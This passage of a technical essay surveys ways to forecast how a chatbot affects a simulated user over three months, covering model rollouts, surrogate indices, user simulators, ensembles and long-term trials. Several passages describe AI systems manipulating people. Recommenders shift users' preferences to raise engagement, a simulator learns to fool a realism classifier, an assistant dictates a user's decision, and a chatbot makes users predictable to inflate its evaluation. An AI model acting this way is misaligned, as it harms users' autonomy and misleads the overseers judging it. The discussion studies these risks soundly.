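The best $k$ depends on two errors. The stored states come from an older controller, and a longer run gives the new one more time to reach the states it would normally visit. But a longer run also accumulates more of the model's error. Let $\epsilon_\pi$ be the difference between the two controllers and $\epsilon_m$ the model's one-step error with the new one, both in total variation. Each later step's reward counts less by a factor $\gamma$, which makes the effective horizon $H = 1/(1-\gamma)$. If no step can earn more than $r_{\max}$, Janner and colleagues' bound on how far the real total reward can fall short of the forecast simplifies to

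$$2\,r_{\max} H \left[\gamma^k H \epsilon_\pi + k\,\epsilon_m\right].$$

One more step adds $\epsilon_m$ to the bracket and removes $\gamma^k \epsilon_\pi$, so a longer run helps only while $\epsilon_m$ is smaller than $\gamma^k \epsilon_\pi$. With $H = 90$, $\epsilon_\pi = 0.10$ and $\epsilon_m = 0.08$, the best length is 20 steps. If $\epsilon_m$ is above 0.10, the best length is zero, which means not using the model. For conversations, both errors are usually close to 1 because messages rarely match exactly, so Nora's developer can't use the formula to choose how long to run the simulation.

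In practice, very short runs worked well. For a one-legged hopping robot, the best schedule lengthened runs gradually from one step to 15. Using single steps throughout kept much of the benefit. Runs of 200 steps were still fairly accurate but trained the controller less well, and runs of 500 were too inaccurate to be useful. On a four-legged robot, MBPO needed 300,000 steps in the environment to match what a method without a model achieved in 3 million. The hopping robot's rewards in the model closely tracked its rewards in the environment, so there was little sign of model exploitation.

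Zhang, Kuppannagari and Prasanna (2020), in *Maximum Entropy Model Rollouts*, used only single simulated steps and matched MBPO's final performance with a quarter of the controller updates. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) adapts its simulated runs to where the model seems reliable. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that MBPO's training data often contains 5 to 20 times as many simulated steps as real ones, and that the real steps help counter the model's bias.

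A developer can't use short runs alone to predict where Nora will be on day 90 with a new chatbot. Simulating days 88 to 90 requires a real record of day 87, and before release nobody has used the new chatbot for 87 days. The available records show people after 87 days with the old one, so a three-day run from there predicts how the new chatbot would affect people whom the old one had already influenced. The developer could start each short run where the previous one ended, but that would be a long rollout again. Short runs are therefore better suited to training a chatbot than to forecasting its long-term effects.

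### Predicting the endpoint directly

Another option is to predict day 90 from day 1 without using predictions for the days between. Asadi and colleagues' 2019 multi-step model has $H$ predictors. The first predicts one step ahead, the second two steps, and so on. Each takes the true starting state and the actions since then as input. In their bound on the error in total reward, a one-step model's error at step $h$ has weight $H - h$, because it can affect every later step. For 90 steps, these weights total 4,005. With the multi-step model, each predictor's error counts once, for a total weight of 89.

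Predicting Nora's leaning 60 days ahead is harder than predicting tomorrow's, so the multi-step model has the advantage only if its errors grow slowly as it predicts further ahead. In tests on three simple control tasks, with predictions up to eight steps ahead, it did at least as well as the one-step model. Training took $H$ times as much computation, though total running time less than doubled.

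For Nora, the main drawback is the data required. The day-90 predictor needs records that last 90 days, and each record supplies only one example. The predictor also needs the chatbot's replies, which depend on what Nora writes. In a rollout, the developer would have to generate the chatbot's next reply from the prediction for day 40, so a mistake there could still affect the prediction for day 90.

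Companies face a similar problem when they want to know the effect of a product change after a year but can test it for only a few weeks. The surrogate index, developed by the economist Susan Athey and colleagues, combines a short experiment with older long-term records. The developer first uses the older records to learn how a long-term outcome $Y$ depends on short-term measurements $S$ and background facts $X$:

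$$\mu(s, x) = E[\,Y \mid S = s,\; X = x\,].$$

In Nora's case, $Y$ could be whether someone has resigned by day 90, and $S$ their leaning and number of job applications by day 14. The developer then randomly assigns new people to use the chatbot or not, measures $S$ after two weeks and calculates $\mu$ for each person. The difference between the two groups' average $\mu$ is the estimated long-term effect, so the developer doesn't have to simulate days 15 to 90.

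*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists three assumptions behind this estimate. The first is that no hidden factor affects both who gets the treatment and their outcomes, which random assignment ensures. The second, surrogacy, is that the treatment provides no further information about $Y$ once $S$ and $X$ are known, so the short-term measurements must capture the chatbot's whole effect on $Y$. The third is comparability, which *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) describes as short-term and long-term outcomes having the same relationship in the old data and the new.

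Suppose that in the older records, people whose leaning was 0.10 higher on day 14 were 0.08 higher on day 90. If the new chatbot raises leanings by 0.10 in two weeks, the index predicts a long-term effect of 0.08. But the real effect could be close to zero if the rise comes from pep talks that soon wear off, or much larger if the chatbot also makes people dependent on it in a way that appears only in the second month.

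The persuasion experiments show how wrong such a conversion can be. The simplest version, which *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) calls an "autosurrogate", multiplies the short-term effect by a conversion factor. Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up on policy opinions gives a factor of 14%. That factor would have cut Costello and colleagues' 16.8-point effect on conspiracy beliefs to 2.4 points, but nearly all of the original effect lasted. The follow-ups came at different times, but that can't explain much of the gap if most political persuasion fades within weeks.

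The method has worked better in business. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), the method's estimates after the first month were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue over 18 months. Choosing whom to target by short-term revenue alone did not detectably improve on existing practice. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) tried the method on experiments at Netflix and concluded that faster testing was probably worth the loss of reliability. That conclusion applies to many product decisions taken together, so it allows for mistakes in individual ones.

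Short-term measurements can fail as surrogates for a long-term outcome even when the whole effect passes through them, because a hidden trait may influence both. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) gives the example of a change that makes loyal subscribers much more active and wavering ones slightly less active. Average activity rises, but more people cancel. A chatbot could similarly please its contented users while making things worse for the few who were already struggling.

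### Practice with its own mistakes

If long rollouts are unavoidable, developers can train the simulator on the kind of input it will receive. Asadi and colleagues credit Talvitie (2014) and Venkatraman and colleagues (2015) with a method called hallucination, which prepares a model for the false inputs it generates. Venkatraman and colleagues' version, Data as Demonstrator, runs the model forward from a real state and pairs each predicted state with the recorded state for the following step. These pairs join the training data, and the process repeats. Unlike DAgger, it needs no new answers from an expert, because the recording supplies them.

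In the example from the first section, the real Nora stayed at 0.50 while the simulator predicted 0.54, 0.60 and 0.69. The new training examples would teach it to go from each of those numbers back to 0.50. This would correct the exaggerated momentum, but the recording doesn't show what Nora would do if she were actually at 0.60. If she closed a tenth of the gap to 0.50 each day, she would move to 0.59. The retrained simulator moves her straight back to 0.50, so a chatbot that could raise her leaning would appear to have almost no lasting effect. Conversations add a further problem because the chatbot replies to the simulated message, while Nora's next recorded message answered a different chatbot reply.

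TRACER avoids that mismatch by comparing whole conversations instead of individual replies. Chen and colleagues first trained it to imitate customers' messages in 8,040 real sessions. It then held eight conversations with a fixed assistant for each real customer, and reinforcement learning favored the ones that most resembled the real session. One part of the reward depended on whether the final commitment scores matched. Another compared the sequences of scores:

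$$R_{\text{traj}} = \exp\left[-\alpha\,\frac{D + \beta\,|\hat{T} - T|}{T}\right]\eta.$$

Here $D$ is the difference that remains after aligning the two sequences, $T$ and $\hat{T}$ are the lengths of the real and simulated conversations, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the strength of the penalties. The factor $\eta$ lowers the reward when the simulated customer's commitment hardly changes. This makes TRACER quite different from the consistency training of simulated patients, which rewarded staying the same. TRACER's training also gave less credit to turns followed by large departures from the real customer's path.

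TRACER beat the best alternative by 11.4 points on the F1 score, which here measures how well a simulator identifies the customers who leave contact details. It also came closer to the real groups in content and in the share of customers who left their details. But the tests used the company's existing assistant, which followed a standard procedure that allowed little variation, so they provide little evidence of how simulated customers would respond to a very different assistant.

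Rewarding a simulator for matching one real session can also make its behavior too predictable. If 60% of customers with a certain profile leave their details, a simulator that always leaves them earns a higher outcome reward than one that leaves them 60% of the time. The same problem arises with the survey answers of people who waver. TRACER's good results on the groups suggest that this wasn't a serious problem over 3 to 15 turns. To train a simulator of Nora in the same way, the developer would need thousands of complete three-month records and would have to simulate eight 90-turn conversations for each.

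### Better models of users

A more accurate user model reduces the one-step error, though this helps much less when the growth factor is high. UserLM-2.0 is meant to combine the realistic style of models trained on users' messages with the ability of general chat models to stick to a task. To build it, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026, *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*) started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on real users' messages and improved it with reinforcement learning. The reward covered whether the simulated user mentioned everything the task required, ended the conversation at the right time and sounded natural. To judge naturalness, they trained a small classifier to tell real users from simulated ones.

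The simulator learned to fool a fixed classifier within 75 training steps by writing longer messages in fewer turns. Gul and colleagues therefore retrained the classifier every 25 steps on the simulator's latest conversations. They counted a conversation as valid if it had no basic faults, ended properly, covered at least 80% of the task and was classified as human-written by at least one of three detectors. UserLM-2.0 produced valid conversations 46.2% of the time, compared with 14.1% for the strongest earlier user simulator.

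This is a large improvement, but more than half of the conversations still failed a fairly lenient test. Training allowed at most five user turns and used the same assistant model as testing. The simulated users also had a fixed task, such as getting help with a piece of writing. A simulator that faithfully conveys a fixed task may still be poor at simulating a person who changes their mind.

Kang and colleagues propose a different combination, which they call a tandem model. A model without chat training writes several possible messages, and a chat model selects one without rewriting it. This keeps the variety of the first model's writing while the chat model rejects messages that don't fit the conversation. Tandem models had the best overall accuracy and diversity in the experiments, but the experiments tested single messages after real histories, so they don't show how tandem models perform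 in a rollout.

Repeated selection could turn noise into bias. Suppose the candidates for Nora's message vary randomly in how keen she sounds, with a standard deviation of 0.01 in her leaning, and the chat model always picks the keenest of eight. Her leaning then shifts upwards by an average of 0.014 a day. With a growth factor of 1, this adds up to the full width of the scale in about 70 days. A selector that predicted Nora accurately might instead remove the untuned model's mistakes.

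Kang and colleagues also recommend adding any new traits that come up in a simulation to the description, so that later messages stay consistent with them. This works for an invented person, but Nora is real, and it would make a mistaken guess about her, such as a husband who wants her to stay, a permanent part of the input.

Training on one person's own words comes closer to what Nora's developer needs. In *Point of Order*, Merrill and Srivastava (2025) turned public recordings of a court, a school board and a district council into transcripts labelled by speaker. They fine-tuned three large models on the transcripts and simulated whole meetings. A classifier then predicted which participant had produced each statement, and they measured drift as the change in its accuracy between the first and last tenth of the meeting. Fine-tuning reduced the average size of this change from 0.128 to 0.080,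 and drift fell in 12 of 18 comparisons. Tossing a coin 18 times gives at least 12 heads about 12% of the time, so the count alone is weak evidence.

The average depends heavily on the court hearings, the smallest of the three collections, with ten transcripts. Across four comparisons on those hearings, two models' drift fell by a total of 1.06. The total reduction across all 18 comparisons was about 0.86, so in the other 14, drift became slightly worse on average. Some of the remaining drift in the fine-tuned models was an improvement, because speakers became easier to recognize as the meeting went on. Merrill and Srivastava suggest that later parts of a simulation look more like the training examples, which always included earlier discussion.

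Recognizable speech also doesn't guarantee consistent opinions. Fine-tuning did not reliably improve how often a simulated speaker's vote matched the views they had expressed earlier. With statements labeled by purpose, the rate for one of the three models fell from 0.89 to 0.70 after fine-tuning. The mismatches may have occurred because the simulators could process only the latest 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words, and no longer had the speaker's earlier statements.

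### Ensembles

Developers can't use these improvements to detect when a particular prediction is wrong. One common warning sign is disagreement within an ensemble, a group of models trained on the same prediction task. Janner and colleagues trained each model on a different random sample of their data. The models' predictions tend to be similar where data are plentiful and differ where data are scarce, so a developer can end a rollout once the predictions differ too much.

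Suppose model $i$ predicts Nora's leaning with an error of $\beta + \varepsilon_i$, where $\beta$ is a bias that all the models share and $\varepsilon_i$ is the model's own random error. The spread of the predictions depends only on the $\varepsilon_i$. If $\beta$ is 0.20, five models could agree almost perfectly and all be wrong by about 0.20. Resampling the data doesn't help, because a bias in the records will appear in nearly every sample.

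Using models from different companies may not help either. The three untrained models that Chuang and colleagues tested all made simulated groups converge at least three times as much as real ones, so agreement between models is not evidence of accuracy. Disagreement can still be a useful warning, as when GPT-4.1 kept opposing camps apart and Claude Opus 5 brought them together.

How the developer combines the models also matters. Janner and colleagues picked a member at random for every step, which is reasonable over a few steps but would hide some of the uncertainty over 90 days. If half the models push Nora up by 0.01 a day and the other half push her down by 0.01, switching at random gives final leanings with a standard deviation of about 0.09 at a growth factor of 1. Keeping the same model throughout would push the simulated Nora to one end of the scale or the other in 50 days, which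 better reflects the ensemble's uncertainty. This approach requires at least one full rollout per model.

### Asking the real person again

The most direct correction is re-anchoring, which replaces the simulated state with a fresh observation of the real person. If the observation is exact, the error starts again from zero. With an error of 0.01 a day and a growth factor of 1, asking Nora every week how she leans keeps the error to 0.07 at most. Without correction, it reaches 0.90 after 90 days. With a growth factor of 1.5, the error still reaches 0.32 by the end of each week. Her answers will be somewhat noisy, and regular questions about resigning might affect what she thinks.

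Re-anchoring suits a service that already has users and wants to predict their next week. It can't extend a forecast made before release, because the observations it needs don't exist yet. For example, a prediction for day 90 that uses the leaning Nora reports on day 84 covers only six days.

For a counterfactual evaluator, re-anchoring makes the result worse. Nobody can question the Nora who never used the chatbot, and the real Nora's answers already include its influence. In an earlier example, she would have stayed at 0.50 without the chatbot, but it gradually moved her to 0.68 by day 90, so its true influence was 0.18. If the developer corrects both rollouts every week with her real answers, both restart from 0.67 on day 84. The one without the chatbot stays there, the other reaches 0.68, and the apparent influence is 0.01. The corrections keep both rollouts close to the real Nora, which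 removes most of the difference the developer wanted to measure.

To undo this, the developer would have to subtract the chatbot's influence from each answer, but that influence is the unknown quantity. Some new information is safe to use in both rollouts. If Nora's employer announces on day 40 that it is closing her office, she would have heard the news with or without the chatbot. A job offer on day 40 is less clearly safe, since she may have applied only because the chatbot encouraged her.

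The developer can also randomly assign some people to a comparison group that goes without the chatbot for three months, then simulate the same people and compare the simulated results with the real ones. If the real group averages 0.54 on day 90 and the simulated one 0.62, the developer can subtract 0.08 from the simulated average without the chatbot. This removes a bias that every ensemble member might share. With 400 people whose leanings have a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error of the real average is only 0.015. The group also has to avoid similar chatbots, which may be hard to arrange for three months.

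But the correction applies to the average. Nora might have ended at 0.20 or 0.90 without the chatbot, and subtracting 0.08 from her simulated result doesn't show which. Comparing her only with similar people helps to a limited extent. If just 16 of the 400 have a similar job, age and starting opinion, the standard error rises to 0.075, and those 16 will still differ from Nora and from one another.

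Even a very large experiment can't show how the chatbot changed each person's decision. If half of each group resigns, the chatbot may have had no effect on anyone, or it may have made everyone do the opposite of what they would otherwise have done.

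## Judging an AI by what a simulated person concludes after months

A developer who judges a chatbot by what Nora would conclude after three months needs a score to decide whether the chatbot is good enough to release. Choosing between two versions takes only a ranking, which a simulation can get right even when its scores are badly wrong.

### Recommenders judged by users they never influenced

The clearest worked example is the 2022 experiment on recommender systems by Carroll and colleagues. They could check the simulation's evaluation against the truth because their "true" users were themselves hand-built simulations. Each user's preferences were represented by a direction on a circle, and the user valued items more the closer they lay to that direction. Users usually chose the items they valued more from a list. Their preferences then shifted towards ones they expected the recommender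 to satisfy more easily.

A second model was trained to learn how these users changed, using data that a company would have. The data consisted of 7,500 records, each with ten lists and the user's choices. The model learned to infer preferences from past choices and to predict the next choice. Carroll and colleagues could then use it to simulate users over time with a new recommender, or with a random one that represented having no recommender.

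They scored each recommender on the items $x_t$ that users chose, in three ways:

$$\sum_t \left[\,x_t \cdot u_t + x_t \cdot u_0 + x_t \cdot u_t^{\text{rnd}}\,\right].$$

The first term is engagement, the value of the items to users given their preferences at that moment, $u_t$. The second values the items by users' original preferences, $u_0$. The third uses the preferences they would have had with the random recommender, so it values the items as a counterfactual evaluator would. A recommender that changes people's preferences to suit its items can do well on the first term but will do badly on the other two.

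Carroll and colleagues trained "unpenalised" recommenders to maximise engagement alone and "penalised" ones to maximise the total. They trained one of each on the true users and one of each inside the learned model.

| Recommender | True total | Estimated total | True counterfactual verdict | Estimated counterfactual verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpenalised, trained on true users | 6.33 | 8.91 | −1.09 | 2.05 |
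| Unpenalised, trained in the model | 3.36 | 7.17 | −1.83 | 1.48 |
| Penalised, trained on true users | 16.05 | 14.87 | 4.57 | 3.88 |
| Penalised, trained in the model | 15.52 | 15.15 | 4.43 | 4.41 |

The model correctly places both penalised recommenders far above both unpenalised ones, but it gives the unpenalised recommender trained inside it a total of 7.17, more than twice the true 3.36. It also reverses the order of the two penalised recommenders, ranking the one trained inside it higher although the other is better by 0.53 points. That gap is unlikely to be chance, since the standard errors are all below 0.1. Carroll and colleagues' statement that the relative order of the recommenders stays the same therefore isn't quite right.

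Most of the overestimate for the unpenalised recommender, about 3.3 of 3.8 points, comes from the counterfactual verdict. The model gets the sign of this verdict wrong for both unpenalised recommenders, so a developer who released anything with a positive verdict would have released both. The errors in the verdict may arise because it depends on two rollouts, and the unpenalised recommender takes users far from where they would otherwise have been. Ordinary model exploitation seems less likely, because training inside the model rewarded only engagement, which the model estimated almost exactly (6.49, against a true 6.40).

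### When a ranking survives

Suppose option A is truly better than option B by $\Delta$, and the simulator's errors in scoring them are $e_A$ and $e_B$. The simulator ranks them correctly as long as

$$e_B - e_A < \Delta.$$

An error that affects both recommenders equally cancels out of the comparison. $\Delta$ was about 12 points between the two recommenders trained inside the model, so an error of 4 points couldn't reverse their order. The gaps were smaller on engagement alone, and the recommender with the highest true engagement of the four ranked only third in the model.

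Suppose one chatbot moves Nora by 0.18 with arguments and another moves her by 0.10 with pep talks. A simulator that doubles every influence gives 0.36 and 0.20, which keeps the order right. But one that triples only the effect of pep talks gives 0.18 and 0.30, so the developer wrongly concludes that the second chatbot influences her more. Rankings are therefore most reliable between chatbots that influence people in similar ways, because the simulator's errors are then more likely to be similar.

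Carroll and colleagues also considered users who have already spent time with a recommender. Simulating these users forward from today would treat the recommender's past influence as part of who they are. The researchers therefore propose using one network to infer a user's original preferences from the recorded choices, and another to simulate how those preferences would have changed with a different recommender. If Nora had already used the chatbot for a month, the developer would estimate what she was like before that month, then simulate the month again without the chatbot.

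Errors that shrink over time make this harder. With a growth factor of 0.9 a day, two versions of Nora who start 0.10 apart are only 0.004 apart after 30 days, so her recent messages contain almost no information about her starting point. The developer would have to rely on what she wrote in the first few days.

### An error budget for three months

Carroll and colleagues' runs had ten steps. If Nora and her chatbot have 20 exchanges a day, they will have about 1,800 in three months. The budget that follows uses assumed values for illustration.

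Suppose the developer wants the average error in the final leaning to stay below 0.05. If the simulator starts in the right place and its growth factor is 1, the bias per turn must be below $0.05/1800$, or about 0.00003. To find out whether it is, the developer could run a teacher-forced test and average the errors. If single predictions miss by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1, a bias of that size stands out by two standard errors only after

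$$n = \left(\frac{2 \times 0.1}{0.05/1800}\right)^2 \approx 52 \text{ million turns},$$

which is 28,800 people's complete records.

The alternative is to compare the simulated average on day 90 with the real one. If people's final leanings have a standard deviation of 0.3, this takes

$$n = \left(\frac{2 \times 0.3}{0.05}\right)^2 = 144 \text{ people}.$$

The endpoint test needs so many fewer people because it includes the noise of a single turn once per person instead of 1,800 times. If the 0.1 were real, lasting movement in people's opinions, it would add up to a spread of 4.2 over 1,800 turns, more than four times the width of the scale. Most of the 0.1 must therefore come from misreading someone's leaning in a single message, or from brief swings that soon reverse.

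The endpoint test also works without knowing the growth factor, which the teacher-forced budget depends on heavily.

| Growth factor per turn | Largest tolerable bias per turn | Turns needed to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.0005 | 160,000 |
| 1 | 0.00003 | 52 million |
| 1.001 | 0.00001 | about 400 million |

If errors shrink by 1% a turn, a teacher-forced test is practical, since the 160,000 turns it needs are only about 89 people's records. But the developer would first have to show that errors shrink, and in any short run it is hard to tell errors shrinking by 1% a turn from errors growing by 0.1%.

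A test with 144 people, the minimum, would miss a bias of exactly 0.05 about half the time. Catching it 80% of the time takes about 290 people. Measuring the chatbot's influence requires a second group that doesn't use it. Each group then needs 288 people to match the precision of a single group of 144, because the difference between two averages is noisier than either one. These sample sizes apply only to averages, not to Nora as an individual.

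### Judging behaviour over six turns

Large evaluations of how chatbots affect people use much shorter simulations. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* reports results for ten assistants in 48,540 simulated conversations, none longer than six turns. Over six turns, a simulator with a growth factor of 1 could have a bias of 0.008 a turn and still end within 0.05. That per-turn bias is 300 times the limit in the three-month budget.

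The benchmark also doesn't measure what the user concludes. Each conversation tests for one of 809 behaviours, such as inviting users to weigh their own options, and a judge model decides whether the assistant showed it. One simulated user has much the same problem as Nora and must choose between a stable job with no prospects and an offer in another city. GPT-5.6 Terra first suggested a way to compare the two. When the user grew frustrated and demanded a definite answer, it replied, "Turn down this offer." After the user challenged this, it went back to discussing the trade-offs. The judge can identify when the assistant took over the decision, but the transcript can't show whether a real person would have followed the advice or still been glad of it three months later.

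The researchers describe their measures as proxies for effects on people, and acknowledge that conversations like these can't represent slower processes, such as dependency and changes of belief. They also instructed the simulated users to try to provoke failures, so the measured rates don't show how often failures occur in ordinary use.

The simulated user also had to pursue set objectives at set turns, such as mentioning a deadline, which makes assistants easier to compare but would be a drawback in a long simulation. When conversations were repeated, the objectives covered differed between runs in 6.1% of cases with these instructions and 18.9% without them. If Nora had to press for an answer on day 30, she would be more predictable but less free to have made up her mind by then.

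As with the recommenders, only the wide gaps in the ranking are dependable. DeepSeek V4 Flash ranks last at avoiding harmful behaviour whether the researchers weight conversations equally or source benchmarks equally, but GPT-5.6 Luna ranks second by the first method and fourth by the second. In 83.3% of the cases that several outside experts reviewed, a majority of them agreed with the judge, which supports the labels but is not evidence about the effects on users.

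### Real endpoints from four-week trials

Trials in which people use a chatbot for weeks can supply real endpoints. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to talk to GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned participants to text or one of two voices, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. At the start, loneliness scores had a standard deviation of 0.77 on a scale from 1 to 4, or 0.26 of the scale's width, which is close to the 0.3 assumed in the budget.

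The participants and the chatbot exchanged more than 300,000 messages. A teacher-forced test for a bias of 0.00003 would need about 170 times as many messages, but the trial's 981 participants are more than enough for an endpoint test. However, the trial had no group without a chatbot. Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could be the reason. Their data could therefore be used to test only the rollout with the chatbot, not the one without it.

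Participants also chose how long to talk, averaging from 1 to 28 minutes a day. Those who talked longer ended up lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot. The chatbot may have caused this, or lonely people may have talked to it more. Either way, this is another reason not to fix the number of turns per day in a simulation.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran a larger trial, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked to a Llama model for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers altered the model's internal activity to create five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking, and randomly assigned participants to them. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation with one version and answered questions again a month later.

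The trial directly tests whether small effects accumulate with daily contact, as they did in the earlier calculation where each conversation moved Nora by 0.01 and 3% of the total faded each day. A single conversation with a warm version instead of a cold one made no detectable difference a month later in people's belief that AI is conscious or their wish for AI companionship. After four weeks of conversations, the warm versions had raised the belief by 4.9 points out of 100 and the wish by 5.8. People weren't randomly assigned to one conversation or many, but within each study they were randomly assigned to warm or cold versions. So repeated contact seems able to build up an effect that one conversation doesn't produce.

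These effects are about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a simulator that was off by 0.05 could miss them entirely or double them. Reducing the tolerance to 0.01 multiplies the required sample size by 25, to 3,600 people for an endpoint test and 1.3 billion turns for a teacher-forced one. If the simulator has the same bias with both versions, the bias cancels and less precision is enough.

Even a perfect forecast of people's first-day reactions would have been a misleading guide to later weeks. In the first conversation, people found the warm versions more engaging by 11 points. By the twentieth, the lead had shrunk to 4, because people tired of the warm versions and slowly came to like the cold ones more. At that rate, the cold versions would have overtaken the warm ones after about 11 more conversations. Nobody measured whether this happened, but a developer who ranked chatbots by simulated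 first impressions could get the wrong order for day 90.

What people wanted at the end was also a poor guide to what had helped them. Users of the warm versions felt sadder about parting from the chatbot, but their emotional health was no different (0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.05). A simulator could correctly predict that Nora will want to keep her chatbot and still give an unreliable assessment of it. The people in Kirk and colleagues' single-conversation group come close to being judges whom the chatbot barely influenced, but the comparison is weaker because participants weren't randomly assigned between the two studies.

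Four weeks is only a third of Nora's three months. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) mentions research that followed new users of the companion chatbot Replika for 12 weeks, but only 28 of them. With a spread of 0.3, a bias must exceed about 0.11 to be detectable in an average over 28 people.

### Testing a three-month simulation

TRACER's comparison with real customers covered sessions of 3 to 15 turns, and the group discussions in DEBATE lasted half an hour at most. Results from such short interactions can't establish how accurate a simulator is on day 90. A convincing test would need a trial comparing a group that uses the chatbot with a group that doesn't, and forecasts that the developer fixed before the trial began.

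Kirk and colleagues registered their trial's design in advance, and a developer could also register a simulator's forecasts, including the average leaning in each group on each measurement day and the range that should contain 90% of people. Otherwise it is too easy to adjust the simulator until it fits the results. If a useless simulator has a 5% chance of passing the test, a developer who tries 20 unrelated useless versions has a 64% chance that at least one passes.

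Measuring people several times along the way helps to show how the error grows. If the simulation starts in the right place and has a constant bias and growth factor, the recursion gives

$$\frac{e(2T)}{e(T)} = 1 + L^T.$$

If a simulator's average error is 0.030 on day 30 and 0.045 on day 60, then $L^{30}$ is 0.5, the daily growth factor is about 0.98, and the error will level off at 0.06. If another simulator's error is 0.030 and then 0.090 on the same days, $L^{30}$ is 2, and the error will reach 0.21 by day 90. The two simulators look the same on day 30. The developer must let the simulation run without re-anchoring, because re-anchoring would hide the growth. The trial would also have to be large, because with 144 people the standard error is 0.025, almost as large as the error on day 30. With 10,000 people it is 0.003.

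The chatbot in the trial should be new to the simulator, as it would be before a release. With data like Kirk and colleagues', a developer could run a modest version of this test by fitting the simulator to people who used four of the versions and predicting the results for the fifth. The warmest version would be the hardest to predict, because people liked the chatbot more as it became moderately warm but less when it became very warm. A simulator that continued the upward trend would overestimate how much people liked the warmest version.

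Finally, the simulator has to beat the forecast that nothing changes. This is harder than it sounds, because people's scores at the end of a month are usually close to their scores at the beginning. Fang and colleagues report a coefficient of 0.88 between initial and final loneliness. If that is also the correlation, and the spread stays the same, a forecast of no change has a typical error of

$$0.77\sqrt{2(1-0.88)} \approx 0.38$$

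points on the four-point scale. The best straight-line forecast from the initial score has an error of 0.37, which is hardly better. A simulator that reads every conversation should do better than both, or the conversations have added nothing to its forecast.

A simulator can keep its error in a group average within the budget and still do worse than a forecast of no change. If the real average moves by 0.03 and the simulator is off by 0.04, it meets the target of 0.05, but a forecast of no change would be off by only 0.03. For the chatbot's influence, the equivalent forecast is zero influence.

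A test of leanings doesn't check the verdict itself. On day 90, the developer could show people in the chatbot-free group the advice the chatbot gave others in similar situations and ask them to rate it. The simulated counterfactual evaluator would have to predict their average rating. Carroll and colleagues' model got this score most wrong, so accurately forecasting how chatbot users behave wouldn't be enough.

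### Extrapolated wishes that spread widely

Suppose the developer runs Nora's three months a hundred times without the chatbot, and she resigns in 55 of them. It isn't obvious how much weight the majority result should get. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, discussed a similar problem on a much larger scale. He proposed that a powerful AI should be guided by what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. He used "spread" for cases where this extrapolation becomes unpredictable because of chance, missing information or a calculation too large to carry out. For example, someone might have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow.

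On this view, a wide spread is a reason to give the extrapolation less weight. Yudkowsky later explained that the AI should act only where people's extrapolated wishes cohere, and that where those wishes could settle in several different places, it should keep acceptable options open instead of choosing among them. For Nora, a simple version would weight the verdict by $|2p - 1|$, where $p$ is the share of runs in which she resigns. If she resigns in 95% of runs, the weight is 0.90, and at 55% it is 0.10. At 55%, the chatbot would get little credit or blame for the direction in which it moved her, and would be judged more on whether it left both choices open.

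This is a sensible precaution for long simulations, because random errors widen the spread as they accumulate. With noise of 0.01 per turn and a growth factor of 1, the spread reaches 0.42 after 1,800 turns. A simulation that no longer tracks Nora accurately for this reason would automatically count for less.

But spread measures only disagreement between runs. A simulator that always pushes Nora towards resigning can reach the same wrong answer in 95 of 100 runs and still receive nearly full weight. This is a practical concern with language models, because simulated groups converge more than real ones and consistency training can keep a simulated person from changing. In the same trial, the developer can check the spread by counting how many people fall inside the forecast 90% range. With 144 people, an accurate range should contain about 90% of them, give or take 5 percentage points.

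A wide spread of outcomes is ambiguous too. If Nora resigns in 55 of 100 simulated runs, she may really be able to go either way, or the simulator may be too noisy to predict a nearly certain decision. Leaving the choice open respects her real uncertainty in the first case, but in the second it discards a wish that a better simulator would have found.

Another objection is that the rule may leave very little to act on. *CEV*, an online post, concludes that coherence becomes harder to find the further one extrapolates. A commenter suggests first working out what people want in common, then extrapolating only that. A defender of Yudkowsky's approach can reply that it never assumed people's wishes would agree, and that doing little is the right response when they don't. That reply works less well for a chatbot, which has to answer Nora every day whether or not her future wishes are clear. If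 her extrapolated verdict counts for little, the developer has to judge those answers by something else, such as her present approval, which the chatbot may already have influenced.

Giving more weight to predictable futures could also reward a chatbot for making people predictable. In Carroll and colleagues' experiment, users chose less randomly in some regions of the circle, which made them easier to satisfy. This gave recommenders an incentive to move users there, and the one trained on the true users without a penalty concentrated them in a single region. Likewise, a chatbot that pressed Nora until she resigned in 95 of 100 runs would reduce the spread and increase the weight of a verdict it had produced. The developer can prevent this by measuring the spread only in the rollouts without the chatbot.
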